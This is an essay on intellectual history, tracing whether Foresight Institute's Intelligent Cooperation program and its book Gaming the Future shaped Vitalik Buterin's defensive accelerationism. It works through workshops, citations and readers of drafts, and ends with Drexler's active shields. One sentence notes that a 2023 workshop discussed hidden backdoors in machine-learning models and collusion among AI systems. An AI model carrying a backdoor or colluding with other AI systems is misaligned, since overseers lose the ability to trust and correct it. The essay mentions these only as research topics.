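# How Foresight's Intelligent Cooperation program relates to defensive accelerationism and crypto-funded AI strategy

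## Foresight's cooperation program, defensive accelerationism and how influence can be tested

The Foresight Institute is a San Francisco nonprofit research organization that works to speed up useful technologies and limit the harm they can do. Since the late 2010s, some of its staff and associates have argued that people, and eventually AI systems, will do best by dealing with one another voluntarily, over computer systems secure enough that they need little mutual trust. They developed this view in the workshops, seminars and book that make up Foresight's Intelligent Cooperation program.

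Defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, is a proposal to speed up technologies that favor defense over attack and do not concentrate power. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, proposed it in his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. The "d" also stands for decentralized, democratic and differential.

The two outlooks overlap a good deal. Both camps expect new technology to arm attackers, worry that governments will respond with surveillance and central control, and want defenses run by many independent parties. Foresight's book *Gaming the Future* set out this outlook first, in 2022. In October 2024 Foresight's president, Allison Duettmann, posted an updated *Gaming the Future* (2024) on the forum LessWrong and recommended it as an in-depth treatment of themes from the "emerging d/acc community". Whether Foresight's outlook gave rise to defensive accelerationism,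 as this pairing could suggest, depends on who read, met and credited whom, so the people around Foresight matter as much as the ideas.

### From nanotechnology to AI strategy

Christine Peterson and Eric Drexler founded Foresight on the ideas of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler's book on nanotechnology, the precise control of matter at the molecular scale. Foresight Institute now dates its founding to 1986, but its *2023 Intelligent Cooperation Workshop* (Duettmann, Peterson and Miller, 2023) gave 1987. In October 1989, 150 invited participants from three continents met in Palo Alto for Foresight's first conference on nanotechnology (Foresight Institute, *1989*).

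Foresight Institute says it chooses subjects by weighing how much attention an issue already gets against how much its own community could add. When people in AI safety began to worry about a race between developers, Foresight started holding yearly workshops on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work.

Foresight Institute has published reports on three of these AGI strategy meetings. In 2017, participants compared their estimates of when AGI would arrive, decided that scenarios were more instructive than exact dates, and discussed three areas of risk: cybersecurity, near-term AI, and cooperation in the years before AGI. The 2018 meeting dealt with coordination, especially between the United States and China. The reasoning was that ethics, technical alignment and security are hard problems that take time, and a race would tempt developers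 to cut corners on them. On June 20, 2019, a third group met in San Francisco to turn adversarial topics into cooperative ones and sketch concrete solutions.

Foresight says that a lot of other governance work began after that, so it focused its yearly AI workshops on the gap between the computer security and AI safety communities, which it was better placed to fill.

That account is fair but incomplete, because it makes the turn to security and decentralization look later than it was. In March 2017, Peterson, Duettmann and the computer scientist Mark S. Miller, who later wrote *Gaming the Future* together, had already presented a paper on decentralized ways to reduce risks from cyberattack, nanotechnology and AGI. Miller is the chief scientist of Agoric, a company that builds software for blockchains, and he had worked on secure distributed computing for decades. So the program got its format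 and its AI audience from the AGI meetings, but the three were already making the decentralist argument from the start. On March 26, 2020, Miller gave a talk for Foresight, recorded as Foresight Institute's *Intelligent Voluntary Cooperation* (2020), and its title later supplied the book's subtitle.

### Blockchains, cryptocurrencies and zero-knowledge proofs

Understanding much of the program, and nearly all of Buterin's career, requires some knowledge of blockchains. A blockchain is a ledger with identical copies kept on many computers. New entries are added in batches called blocks, and each block contains a short numerical fingerprint of the block before it. Altering an old entry therefore invalidates every later fingerprint, and the other computers reject the altered copy. The computers follow a shared rule to decide which block comes next, without a bank or registrar in charge.

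A cryptocurrency is money that exists as entries in such a ledger. Ethereum's ledger also stores smart contracts, agreements whose terms a program carries out, such as releasing a payment if the goods arrive by Friday. Arthur Breitman, who created the blockchain Tezos, argued in a Foresight seminar that such a system needs to be governed even though each person owns their own coins. As King (2021) summarized his argument in *Intelligent Cooperation*, the network's security is a shared good that somebody has to pay for. And when users disagree over a change to the rules, the ledger can split in two, and the version that most people use wins, whether or not it is better.

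A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a customer could prove that she is over eighteen without revealing her date of birth. Cryptographers have had the idea since the 1980s, but according to King's summary of another session, hardly anyone used it until the cryptocurrency Zcash did in 2016. Zero-knowledge proofs matter for blockchains because every computer on the network ordinarily re-runs every transaction, which is slow and exposes everyone's transactions to everyone else. With a zero-knowledge proof, one computer does the work, the others check a proof that it did the work correctly, and the inputs stay private. In the newer Halo 2 system, a proof can also confirm that an earlier proof was checked, so one final check can verify a long chain of computation.

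### The seminars of 2021

The seminar group initially planned to meet monthly for talks based on chapters of a book that Duettmann, Miller and Peterson were writing, then called *Voluntary Intelligent Cooperation*. In the opening session, summarized in Foresight Institute's *Intelligent Cooperation Intro*, Peterson warned that the means of monitoring and controlling populations were getting cheaper. Miller called the world's software "insecurable". He argued that engineers have known since the 1970s how to build secure systems, but markets pay only for functionality. He expected cryptocurrency to change that, because thieves constantly attack its software and whatever survives will be sound. He also saw blockchains as a safer place to try out forms of governance, since such experiments in the physical world have often killed people. The presenters acknowledged that little of this existed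 yet. When someone asked where smart contracts were in use, the answer was decentralized finance, collectible tokens and "not much else… yet".

King's report covers 2021 in thirty session summaries and lists 44 speakers. It dates the sessions from February to November. King dated the introductory session May 18, but Foresight Institute's *What is happening in the Intelligent Cooperation group* lists it first, ahead of talks that King dated to February. Some of the dates are probably when Foresight posted the recordings, but the year is enough for questions of influence.

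*Gaming the Future* thanks 29 of these speakers in its acknowledgments for shaping the book, and more than half of them worked on blockchains or methods of collective decision-making. Balaji Srinivasan, a former chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, talked about "network states", online communities that bargain with governments and crowdfund territory. Zooko Wilcox worked at the Electric Coin Company, the firm behind Zcash. Breitman's Tezos is a blockchain with a built-in procedure for amending its own rules. Martin Köppelmann represented Gnosis, which builds prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. Federico Ast described Kleros, a service in which anonymous jurors put up a stake, settle a dispute by vote, and lose the stake if they are in the minority. Kate Sills and Chip Morningstar of Agoric spoke about property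 and contracts in software.

Others had come to the subject of collective decision-making through economics or politics. Glen Weyl, a political economist at Microsoft, founded the RadicalxChange Foundation, which promotes new rules for voting and for funding public goods. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, told the group about releasing the record of every meeting after ten days of joint editing, which makes participants think about how later generations will judge them. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, wanted people to vote on what they value and bet on what will achieve it. His colleague Alex Tabarrok had designed a contract to get strangers to pay for a public good.

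### *Gaming the Future*

The first edition appeared in 2022, most likely in the spring. King still called the book an unpublished draft in December 2021. Foresight Institute's *2022 Group launch* (2022) announced a book club for March early that year, but the club ran weekly through May and June, according to an undated invitation from Duettmann, Peterson and Miller. The invitation already offered the text online as a "living book", with cash bounties for readers whose ideas improved it. The printed version is Duettmann, Miller and Peterson's *Gaming the future* (2022), from Foresight's own press. The institute was citing the book as available by October 2022, at least a year before Buterin's essay.

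*Gaming the Future* starts from the premise that people want different things and that future minds, some of them artificial, will differ even more. Since nobody can settle which values are right for everyone, the book's guiding principle is voluntary cooperation, meaning interaction that each party is free to refuse. It calls for better tools for such cooperation and presents cryptocommerce, its word for trade and contracts that run on cryptographic networks, as especially promising. Because the same technical progress also makes mass violence easier, the book proposes physical defenses in which many parties monitor and check one another, and it counts a state with unchecked power among the dangers. It argues that digital defense requires software that is secure from the foundations up, and that the cryptocurrency economy is where such software can be tested. AI systems would join this network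 of exchange as new players, and civilization as a whole would grow more intelligent.

Miller's seminar on "Paretotropism" presents the underlying theory. He plots two parties' gains from a proposed change on two axes, with the present state of affairs at the center. In the upper right, neither party loses and at least one gains. Such a change is Pareto-preferred, and neither party has a reason to resist it. In the upper left and lower right, one party gains at the other's expense, so each has grounds to expect a fight. That expectation alone does damage, because a party that foresees an attack may strike first. Escrow, reputation, contracts and the rule of law all help people reach the upper right safely, and Miller considered blockchains a new set of tools for doing so. He thought civilization tends to move in that direction, much as a plant grows toward light. The place it would reach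 is called "Paretotopia", and Duettmann credits Miller and Drexler with the key ideas behind it.

The weak point is the assumption that voluntary deals are harmless. Two people who agree on a deal have judged it good for themselves, but bystanders had no say. Sills made a similar point within the program when she explained that new forms of property burden people who never agreed to them. If some sellers start offering trading cards for use on Mondays only, every other buyer has to check what is on sale. The principle is presented as a rule of thumb, though, and the claim is only that voluntary interactions move civilization "gradually" in Pareto-preferred directions.

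The edition matters when comparing this book with Buterin's essay, because a phrase that occurs only in the 2024 text cannot have influenced an essay from 2023. The 2022 text had at least ten chapters, since Foresight Institute recorded a discussion of chapter 10, while the 2024 text has seven and Duettmann describes it as much simplified. The main themes predate the essay, since the original blurb mentions the risks of new technology, authoritarian attempts at control, and cooperation between humans and machines. Duettmann and King (2022), in *Foresight Crypto, AI, and Security Workshop*, recorded Duettmann asking, a full year before d/acc, how cryptographic tools could help civilization cooperate, defend itself, and do both in the face of AI.

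### The workshops of 2022 and 2023

She put that question to some sixty people at a workshop Miller chaired on October 4 and 5, 2022, at the San Francisco offices of the investment firm Fifty Years. According to Foresight Institute's *Join our Foresight Crypto, Security & AI Workshop*, the sponsors were Agoric and Protocol Labs, the company behind the data-storage network Filecoin. The first day consisted of short talks, and on the second, working groups drew up project proposals. Researchers from Worldcoin presented a scheme that uses eye scans to prove that an account belongs to a real person, and Foresight's published program listed a speaker from the AI developer Anthropic on information security for AGI. In her opening remarks, Duettmann complained that cryptographic tools remained undervalued, even in the "crypto" community, which suggests she thought blockchain developers could learn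 from Foresight.

On July 10 and 11, 2023, Duettmann, Peterson and Miller hosted a second workshop at the Internet Archive in San Francisco, inviting sixty researchers, engineers and funders. It focused more on AI than the first. OpenAI's Jan Leike presented the company's plan for aligning superintelligence, and working groups discussed hidden backdoors in machine-learning models and collusion among AI systems. Agoric sponsored again, as did the Filecoin Foundation. In their workshop report, Duettmann and colleagues announced a new AI safety grant program focused on security and cryptography.

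Foresight Institute's announcement, *2023 Intelligent Cooperation* (2023), asked whether these technologies could strengthen defense against civilizational risks. It also asked whether they offered paths for differential technology development, which means choosing which technologies to advance first so that protective ones arrive before the dangers they guard against. Four months later, Buterin published an essay on much the same theme. The phrase "differential technology development" is older than both texts, and Foresight had already used it in King's 2021 report, which makes the coincidence less striking.

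Buterin's name is absent from the 2021 speaker list and from the participant lists of both workshops. This is only weak evidence against a connection, because the seminars had an audience of members whom King did not list, and people also read and talk privately. Contact with other people from the blockchain world is easy to show. Miller works at a blockchain company, his Agoric colleague Dean Tribble is one of the people who oversee Foresight, and blockchain organizations sponsored both events. The series continued with Foresight Institute's *2024 AGI* (2024), a workshop in San Francisco that added multipolar scenarios, in which many actors or AI systems hold power and check one another.

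### Timeline, 2017 to 2026

- March 2017: Peterson, Miller and Duettmann present their paper on decentralized approaches to risk in Los Angeles.
- 2017: Foresight holds its strategy meeting on AGI timeframes and policy.
- 2018: The second AGI meeting takes up coordination between great powers.
- June 20, 2019: The third AGI meeting looks for concrete routes to cooperation.
- March 26, 2020: Miller gives his talk "Intelligent Voluntary Cooperation".
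- 2021: The seminar group hears 44 speakers on themes from the book draft.
- Spring 2022 (probable): The first edition of *Gaming the Future* appears.
- October 4–5, 2022: Miller chairs the workshop on cryptography, AI and security.
- July 10–11, 2023: Foresight holds its second workshop on these subjects at the Internet Archive.
- November 2023: Buterin proposes d/acc.
- 2024: Foresight adds multipolar AI scenarios to the workshop series.
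- October 25, 2024: Duettmann posts the updated edition on LessWrong.
- 2026: Foresight Institute prepares an impact report for its fortieth year.

### Telling influence from resemblance

Foresight's earlier dates and the resemblance between its ideas and Buterin's suggest that he picked them up from Foresight, but do not establish it. Suppose a gardening club prints a leaflet in 1990 that recommends planting marigolds beside tomatoes, and a club in the next county prints the same advice in 1995. The second club may have copied the first, but it is just as possible that both took the advice from the same old almanac, or that each noticed fewer pests near the marigolds.

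If the first leaflet has a misprint that tells readers to leave thirteen feet between tomato plants instead of three, and the second leaflet repeats it, copying looks very likely, because nobody would arrive at thirteen feet by gardening. But if the almanac has the same figure, both leaflets may have taken it from there.

Suppose, for illustration, that 90 in 100 copyists would repeat the marigold advice, and 75 in 100 gardeners who had only the almanac would write it too. Finding the advice in the second leaflet then multiplies the odds of copying by 90/75, or 1.2, which is almost no evidence. If 60 in 100 copyists would carry over the misprint, and only 1 in 1,000 other writers would produce it by accident, finding it multiplies the odds by 600. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely the shared feature is with copying than without. That two texts both favor decentralization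 is weak evidence of copying, like the marigold advice, because thousands of people around cryptocurrency favored decentralization and most of them had never heard of Foresight.

Four questions get at this in any particular case:

1. Did the later author credit the earlier one by name?
2. Did the two have documented contact beforehand?
3. Do the texts share a distinctive detail, such as an unusual term, example or design?
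4. Is there a nearer source, one that the later author is known to have used or that resembles the later text more closely?

A named credit is the best evidence of influence, provided it covers the idea in question. An author who thanks someone for a point about software security has not credited them with an idea about AI. Contact has to come before the later text and involve the right people, and the record of it will always be incomplete. The 2019 AGI meeting, for instance, followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it. A distinctive detail found in both texts is weaker evidence if both sides could have taken it from a third source, so the next step is to check for a nearer source.

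The evidence suggests that Foresight's circle influenced Juan Benet, the founder of Protocol Labs and a leading figure in the blockchain community. At the October 2022 workshop, he gave a talk called "Crypto Tools for Paretotopia". "Paretotopia" is an unusual word that comes from Miller and Drexler, and Miller chaired the workshop. No closer source for the word is apparent. Benet also endorsed Foresight Institute's *Gaming the Future*, calling it "a masterpiece of modern philosophy". Showing that Foresight influenced Buterin would require separate evidence.

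The answers lead to one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | What it means | In the gardening case |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited | The idea reached the later group from Foresight's circle by a documented route | The second secretary thanks the first club, or repeats a misprint that is not in the almanac |
| Common source | Both groups took the idea from the same earlier work | Both secretaries used the almanac |
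| Independent convergence | Both groups reached a similar idea with no documented route between them | Each secretary noticed the effect in her own garden |
| Later adoption | Someone made the link after both ideas existed, for example by relabeling older work | In 2000 the first club reissues its leaflet under the second club's catchier title |

"Independent convergence" is the least secure of these verdicts because it rests partly on finding no evidence of influence, and a single old email could overturn it. A case can also fit two verdicts, for example if an idea had a common source in 2023 and was given a new label in 2024.

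A test of influence should also consider its direction. Weyl, Breitman, Wilcox and most of the other 2021 speakers came to Foresight to explain work they had done elsewhere, and the authors thanked them for shaping *Gaming the Future*. The exchange continued after publication, when Weyl and Sills joined the session on chapter 5 that Foresight Institute recorded for its podcast. If an idea appears in both the book and Buterin's essay, a speaker from the blockchain world may have been the source for both.

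## The sources Buterin named for his 2023 essay

Buterin published *My techno-optimism* (2023), which Fortune (2023) put at 10,000 words, on his blog on November 27, 2023. He credited other people freely in it, including a pseudonymous blogger and the person who found him a passage in a medical textbook, and thanked eight people by name for reading a draft. He did not mention Foresight or *Gaming the Future*, but three of the eight readers had taken part in Foresight events before he published the essay, and one of those three, Juan Benet, had endorsed the book.

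### What prompted the essay

Six weeks earlier, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had posted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), which called for renewed enthusiasm about technology and for building it through markets. Buterin shared much of this enthusiasm, pointing out that life expectancy rose so much over the past century that both world wars look like brief dips on the chart. But he thought the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that companies seeking profit will not find the right direction by themselves. He argued, for example, that the ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol.

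Buterin was also answering effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that wants technology in general to advance faster. He agreed with its supporters that regulators approve drugs too slowly. He was less comfortable with their enthusiasm for military technology, because they seemed to him to assume that the strongest country would always be one of the good guys.

Ten days before Buterin published the essay, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and gave almost no reasons. Employees threatened to quit en masse, and Altman returned. Buterin took this as a warning about plans to save the world by "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power".

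Buterin had his own evidence that others shared this distrust. That month he had run nine polls across three platforms, asking whether people would rather have one group get advanced AI ten years before everyone else or have everyone wait ten years. On each platform, he asked separately about a corporation, a government and a multinational body. A majority preferred the delay in all nine polls, by at least two to one in seven of them. Buterin admitted that the polls were small, and people who answer polls by a co-founder of Ethereum probably dislike central control more than most.

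Buterin's social circle was divided over AI, and he hoped to combine the best ideas from both sides. Two days after the essay appeared, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2023) described it in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* as a synthesis of ideas that people often consider to be in tension.

All this explains the timing of the essay without any help from Foresight. It does not show where the ideas came from, because someone can hold a view for years before a quarrel prompts him to write it down.

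### The argument from mountains

Buterin compares technologies by whether they make it easier to attack or to defend. By "attack" he means anything that goes against other people's interests and that they feel they have to react to. When defense is easy, fewer people die and less gets destroyed. He also makes the less familiar claim that easy defense helps free and decentralized government survive.

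Switzerland is Buterin's main example. It leaves much of its power to the cantons and decides major questions by referendum, and many residents do not know who the president is. The Alps make the country hard to invade, so the Swiss do not need a strong ruler to protect them. Buterin takes a similar case from the anthropologist James C. Scott, whose book *The Art of Not Being Governed* describes the peoples of Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, who long kept out of the reach of states. The open steppes of Eurasia are his counterexample. Because water can protect a country as mountains do, he also cites the historian Sarah Paine, who contrasts maritime powers with continental ones.

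He wants technology to provide the same kind of protection. A good defense removes one of the usual excuses for central control. If computers are hard to break into, governments have less reason to invade people's privacy to catch hackers. If a vaccine arrives quickly, they have less reason to go after people who spread the disease.

Buterin drew part of this reasoning from a failure of his own. Gitcoin, a platform that pays for public projects in the Ethereum community, uses quadratic funding, a matching scheme that favors projects with many small donors over those with a few large ones. In one round, some of the highest earners were Twitter personalities whose work not everyone valued. Buterin proposed letting people in the next round also pay to take money away from a project, and many participants hated the idea. He concluded that decentralized groups find it very hard to respond to harm,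 which is a reason to want technology that reduces the harm they have to deal with.

The geography is the weakest part of the argument. Mountains have sheltered warlords as well as democrats, and a local tyrant who is hard to attack is also hard to remove. Buterin partly concedes this elsewhere in the essay, noting that a distant emperor leaves room for local strongmen to steal and oppress. His conclusion follows only if the defenses protect individuals and small communities, not just their rulers. This may be why he wants the "d" to stand for decentralization and democracy too.

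Buterin writes that Switzerland and the island states combine "ease of voluntary trade and difficulty of involuntary invasion", which seems to him ideal for human flourishing. This phrase comes especially close to *Gaming the Future*, in which Duettmann, Miller and Peterson also want voluntary cooperation backed by strong defenses. But liberals have praised free trade and safety from invasion for centuries, and Buterin reaches the idea through Scott and Paine, so the likeness is weak evidence that he drew on the book.

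### Four fields of defense

Buterin divides defensive technology into the world of atoms and the world of bits. He splits each in two, the first by size and the second by how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. Nearly everyone agrees that a person who breaks into your wallet is a thief, but people often disagree about which claims on social media are misinformation.

| Field | What it guards against | Some of Buterin's examples |
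|---|---|---|
| Macro physical | War and the collapse of supply chains | Tools for living without long supply chains, satellite internet, settlements on other planets |
| Micro physical | Disease and, later, nanotechnology | Air filtering, open-source vaccines, early detection of epidemics |
| Cyber | Attacks where the attacker is obvious | Secure chips in phones, isolated browser applications, zero-knowledge proofs |
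| Info | Deception where people dispute who is at fault | Community Notes, prediction markets, scam warnings in wallets |

While *Gaming the Future* was still a draft, Foresight Institute described its seminar group as exploring "decentralized defenses against automated physical and digital threats", which is close to a summary of d/acc. But most people would think first of dividing threats into physical and digital. Buterin's scheme is unusual in separating cyber defense from info defense, and Foresight's description doesn't make that distinction.

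He goes into most detail on biology, drawing on work he already knew. In 2021, a windfall of Shiba Inu coins, a joke cryptocurrency, funded two organizations, CryptoRelief and Balvi. CryptoRelief responded to the Covid crisis in India and then built up medical research there. Balvi funds projects against airborne disease, including germ-killing ultraviolet light, cheap air-quality tests and vaccines, on condition that they are open source. Nineteenth-century engineers defeated cholera by cleaning up the water supply, and Buterin wants to do the same for air. He imagines a world that could detect a new pandemic and get people a nasal spray vaccine, all within a month.

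Buterin's essay mentions nanotechnology, the subject on which Peterson and Drexler founded Foresight, only in a parenthesis, as "later nanotech". He would probably have written more about it if he had based his scheme on Foresight's work.

On computer security, Buterin comes closer to Miller's argument that thieves force cryptocurrency software to improve. He observes that anyone who can hack into the owners' wallets could take hundreds of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, yet most of it has not been stolen in over a decade. But Buterin co-founded Ethereum and had spent years watching people try to steal the coins, so he hardly needed to learn this from Miller.

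Buterin also drew his tools for info defense from places he knew firsthand. Community Notes lets Twitter users attach corrections to posts and displays those that people across the political spectrum approve of. Pol.is, an online discussion tool, uses a similar method to find statements that opposed groups both accept. Buterin admits he is stretching the word "defense" to include tools like pol.is, which mainly help well-meaning people agree. He had seen the need for them in 2016 and 2017, when the Ethereum community fought over several changes to its rules. The community gauged opinion partly with Carbonvote, which counted coins, so a few wealthy holders dominated the result.

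### The works he credited

Buterin traces the core of d/acc to differential technology development, an idea from effective altruist literature, and recommends a 2022 paper on the subject by researchers at Oxford. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The credit is believable because Buterin had been in touch with the movement for years. 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist organization that gives career advice, interviewed him in 2019. He could still owe an indirect debt to Foresight's founders, since Drexler played a part in the idea's earlier history.

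Buterin also names two people who had spoken at Foresight's 2021 seminar, but not for anything they said there. He lists Robin Hanson among writers who had responded to Andreessen. Foresight's recordings of Hanson discussing decentralized approaches to AI with Drexler and Miller would have been far more relevant to cite. Near the end, Buterin tells followers of Glen Weyl's "Plurality" that d/acc has room for their interest in better democratic tools. Weyl had written a paper with Buterin in 2018, three years before the seminar, so Buterin did not need Foresight to find him either.

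The economist David Friedman's work shows how two groups can end up with the same idea without either copying the other. In his 2008 book *Future Imperfect*, Friedman predicted a kind of compromise in which cameras and sensors would make the physical world less and less private, while cryptography would keep the online world as private as before or make it more so. Buterin cites the book and describes this outcome as one of his longstanding hopes, though he had come to doubt that it would happen by itself.

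People at Foresight had been thinking about the same contrast. In 2019 Peterson gave a talk called "Meatspace & Cyberspace: How Can We Get the Best of Both", and in 2021 she warned the seminar that surveillance was getting cheaper. "Meatspace" is slang for the physical world, and Buterin also uses it. If he had not mentioned Friedman, someone could infer from the shared word and the talk's date, four years before the essay, that he got the idea from Peterson.

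Buterin names Friedman's book as his source for the forecast, so that conclusion is unnecessary. The book is older than both texts, and programmers had been saying "meatspace" for decades. Only Buterin's use of Friedman is documented here, though. Peterson may also have drawn on Friedman, in which case the two texts share a source, or she may have noticed for herself that cameras were getting cheaper while encryption was getting better, in which case they converged independently.

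### What a missing citation can show

The text of *My techno-optimism* does not name Foresight, Miller, Peterson, Duettmann or Drexler. The closest it comes is a sentence on the Open Agency Architecture, a proposal to split an AI system into separate parts that plan, act and interpret information, with people giving feedback in between. Drexler had published a similar proposal, the open agency model, in February 2023. But Buterin's sentence names no author, and the researcher David Dalrymple had already used the name "Open Agency Architecture" in December 2022. The essay also contains many hyperlinks, which can credit people the text does not name.

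How much this absence matters depends on the author's citation habits. Referees expect a journal article to survey earlier work, but a blogger can cite whatever comes to mind or helps the argument. He may also have forgotten where he first heard an idea, especially if he heard it in conversation. Buterin does not say who told him about an option he had "heard about more recently", which is to build AI tools that strengthen human thinking instead of replacing it.

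He also considered his audience when choosing whom to mention. Near the end of the essay, he explains to e/acc supporters, libertarians, public health advocates and several other groups why d/acc fits what they already believe. Naming a small nonprofit that few of them had heard of would not have helped much.

However, Buterin gives credit even for small help, so the missing citation is some evidence against Foresight's influence. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that he would leave Foresight out if he had drawn on its work, and a 95 percent chance if he had not. The omission then multiplies the odds of influence by 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42, which would lower an initial estimate of 50 percent to about 30 percent. These numbers are invented, but they give a reasonable idea of the scale. A good piece of positive evidence could easily outweigh the omission.

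### The sequel of January 2025

Buterin could also have mentioned Foresight in *d/acc: one year later*, which he posted on January 5, 2025, ten weeks after Duettmann publicly connected her book with d/acc. He thanked Liraz Siri, Janine Leger and volunteers from Balvi for their comments. Again, none of the five appears in the text.

In 2023 Buterin had traced d/acc to effective altruism and illustrated it with Swiss mountains. Now he placed it in a centuries-old liberal tradition, together with John Stuart Mill's emphasis on education alongside liberty. He also cited Stewart Brand, the editor of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, for the slogan "access to tools", and the designer Buckminster Fuller for wanting many people to take part in solving global problems. He compared d/acc with the European Pirate Parties of the late 2000s and their talk of empowerment. He did not mention Mill or Brand in 2023,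 so they can hardly be the only sources of the idea. It seems more likely that he recognized and welcomed the similarities afterwards.

That is a reason to give more weight to the credits in the earlier essay, which Buterin wrote closer to the time, and to count the second omission less heavily than the first. His reason for leaving Foresight out in 2023, whether he had never read the book or did not think it worth mentioning, probably still applied a year later. The sequel does show that Duettmann's post had not prompted him to acknowledge any influence from Foresight.

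### The people who read the draft

Buterin thanked eight readers in 2023: Morgan Beller, Juan Benet, Eli Dourado, Karl Floersch, Sriram Krishnan, Nate Soares, Jaan Tallinn and Vincent Weisser. They came from both sides of the argument over AI. Krishnan was then a partner at Andreessen's venture firm, and Soares led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone unless developers stop trying to build it.

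Benet had by far the closest ties to Foresight. In his "Paretotopia" talk at the October 2022 workshop, he reviewed the tools he found most promising, according to Foresight Institute's *Juan Benet, Filecoin*. Foresight also lists a talk by him with nearly the same title in its book club on chapter 3 of *Gaming the Future*. Either he spoke on the subject twice or Foresight used one recording for both.

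Benet's endorsement appears on the page where Duettmann and her co-authors present the book, alongside those of the legal scholar Primavera De Filippi, the computer scientist Peter Norvig, the novelist David Brin, and Kate Sills of Agoric. Norvig liked the idea of many small voluntary choices that help some people without harming others. Brin was more reserved and praised the book for asking whether competing citizens can head off a dystopia. Benet was the most enthusiastic and thought everyone should have to read it, especially people in positions of power. He is the only one of the five whom Buterin thanked.

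Benet, who admired *Gaming the Future*, read Buterin's essay before it came out. This is the best evidence that ideas could have passed from Foresight to d/acc, and Benet could easily have told Buterin about the book. But no document shows that he did, or what he said about the draft. Writers have also usually settled on their argument by the time they share a draft, and their readers tend to correct mistakes and suggest examples.

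If Benet influenced the essay, it may have been on a different subject. A year later he spoke at d/acc Discovery Day, a day of talks at Ethereum's Devcon conference. His topic, according to Devcon's *Juan Benet*, was neurotechnology as "humanity's next frontier". Buterin ends the essay's discussion of AI by arguing for brain-computer interfaces as a way for people to keep up with the machines. He could have "heard" about that option from Benet. This is a guess, and even if it is right, it would not connect the essay with Foresight's book.

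Tallinn's connection to Foresight was looser. According to Foresight Institute's *Career Advice from Jaan Tallinn*, he was a founding engineer of Skype and later helped found two organizations that work on existential risk, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute. Foresight interviewed him in 2021 at Vision Weekend, its yearly members' festival. Foresight Institute's *Jaan Tallinn* dates that recording to January 2022 and a mentoring session to March 2023, eight months before the essay. He was a guest at both. Having co-founded those two organizations, he would have known the case for protective technologies without Foresight's help, and any advice he gave Buterin on the subject could have come from that work.

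Weisser sat on a panel about research tools at the European edition of the 2021 festival, held in a French château, according to Foresight Institute's *Vision Weekend Europe 2021*. He did not speak in the separate sessions on longevity, molecular machines, AI or cryptocommerce.

The number of readers with Foresight ties, three out of eight, is weak evidence because Foresight invites so many people. It announced more than 40 speakers for the 2021 Vision Weekend alone. Anyone who asked eight well-connected people in technology to read a draft would have a good chance of picking a few who had spoken at a Foresight event. Benet's closeness to the book is stronger evidence than the other two ties combined.

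### Zuzalu and other chances to meet

Buterin and Foresight's people could also have met directly. A likely place was Zuzalu, a two-month gathering in Montenegro in the spring of 2023 that Buterin started, where residents lived together and discussed cryptography, longevity and AI. In *My techno-optimism*, he praises Zupass, an application that came out of the gathering and uses zero-knowledge proofs. Zuzalu residents could use it to prove that they were residents and vote in anonymous polls without revealing their identities. The 2025 sequel includes a chart of how soon people at Zuzalu expected advanced AI.

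In his personal essay *The end of my childhood* (2024), Buterin recalls that many people in leading roles at Zuzalu and similar gatherings were a full decade younger than he was. He mentions Nicole Sun, a 21-year-old core organizer of Zuzalu, who had invited him to a house full of programmers in South Korea the year before. There is no known record of Duettmann, Miller, Peterson or Drexler attending Zuzalu. But hundreds of people used Zupass there, and someone who visited for a week could easily have left no trace online.

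Buterin is also not known to have attended or spoken at any Foresight event before November 2023. Duettmann was somewhat involved in cryptocurrency circles. CoinDesk's *Allison Duettmann* lists her as a moderator at Consensus 2023, a large cryptocurrency conference, but this doesn't show that she met Buterin.

Independent convergence is the best explanation for the essay as a whole. Buterin named other sources for his main ideas, much of the rest came from his own work on Ethereum and pandemics, and the closest parallels with Foresight's texts are points many people in his position would have made. The main reason for doubt is that Benet may have discussed *Gaming the Future* with Buterin before the essay appeared, which either man could still confirm.

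## Building defenses before weapons, from Drexler to Bostrom to d/acc

The central idea of defensive accelerationism, that people should develop protective technologies before the dangers arrive, traces back to Eric Drexler, a founder of Foresight. Buterin credited the idea to effective altruist writers, who got it from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom explained it in 2002 using a danger and a defense that he took from Drexler. But he published some fifteen years before the Intelligent Cooperation program began, so a debt to Drexler would not show that Buterin owed anything to the program.

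### Drexler's active shields

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler described assemblers, molecular machines that could build almost anything out of atoms, including copies of themselves. His worst fear was that a self-copying machine, or replicator, would get loose and destroy the living world. Writers had worried about runaway replicators since the 1910s. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical survey, Drexler was the first to discuss safeguards for molecular-scale replicators.

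Drexler's main safeguard was the active shield, an automated defense made of tiny machines that would fight dangerous replicators much as white blood cells fight germs. He called it "active" to distinguish it from a fixed wall, which might keep out small replicators but would not hold against a large and organized enemy.

Drexler expected the attacker to have a head start. A dangerous replicator is far simpler to design than a system that can stop it, just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system. Engineers would also need assemblers to build the shield, and a malicious group with assemblers could already build the weapon. The weapon would therefore become possible before the shield was ready, but the shield could still be finished before anyone hostile built the weapon.

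If a hostile group could build a dangerous replicator in ten years and a working shield took fourteen, the world would be exposed for four years. If the leading countries delayed the group by three years and finished the shield two years sooner, the shield would be ready a year before the replicator.

Drexler had several ideas for gaining this time. He called whoever developed assemblers first the "leading force" and hoped it would be an alliance of democracies. It could hand out limited assemblers, which would make houses or computers but nothing dangerous. Researchers could experiment in sealed laboratories the size of a thumb, whose contents would burn up if anyone tried to open them. The leading force could also destroy the records of how it had made the first assemblers. Drexler admitted that these measures would only delay other groups, and that nothing short of totalitarian policing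 could stop them indefinitely. He hoped that in the meantime AI systems would do engineering so fast that one year of their work would put the shield's designers a million years ahead.

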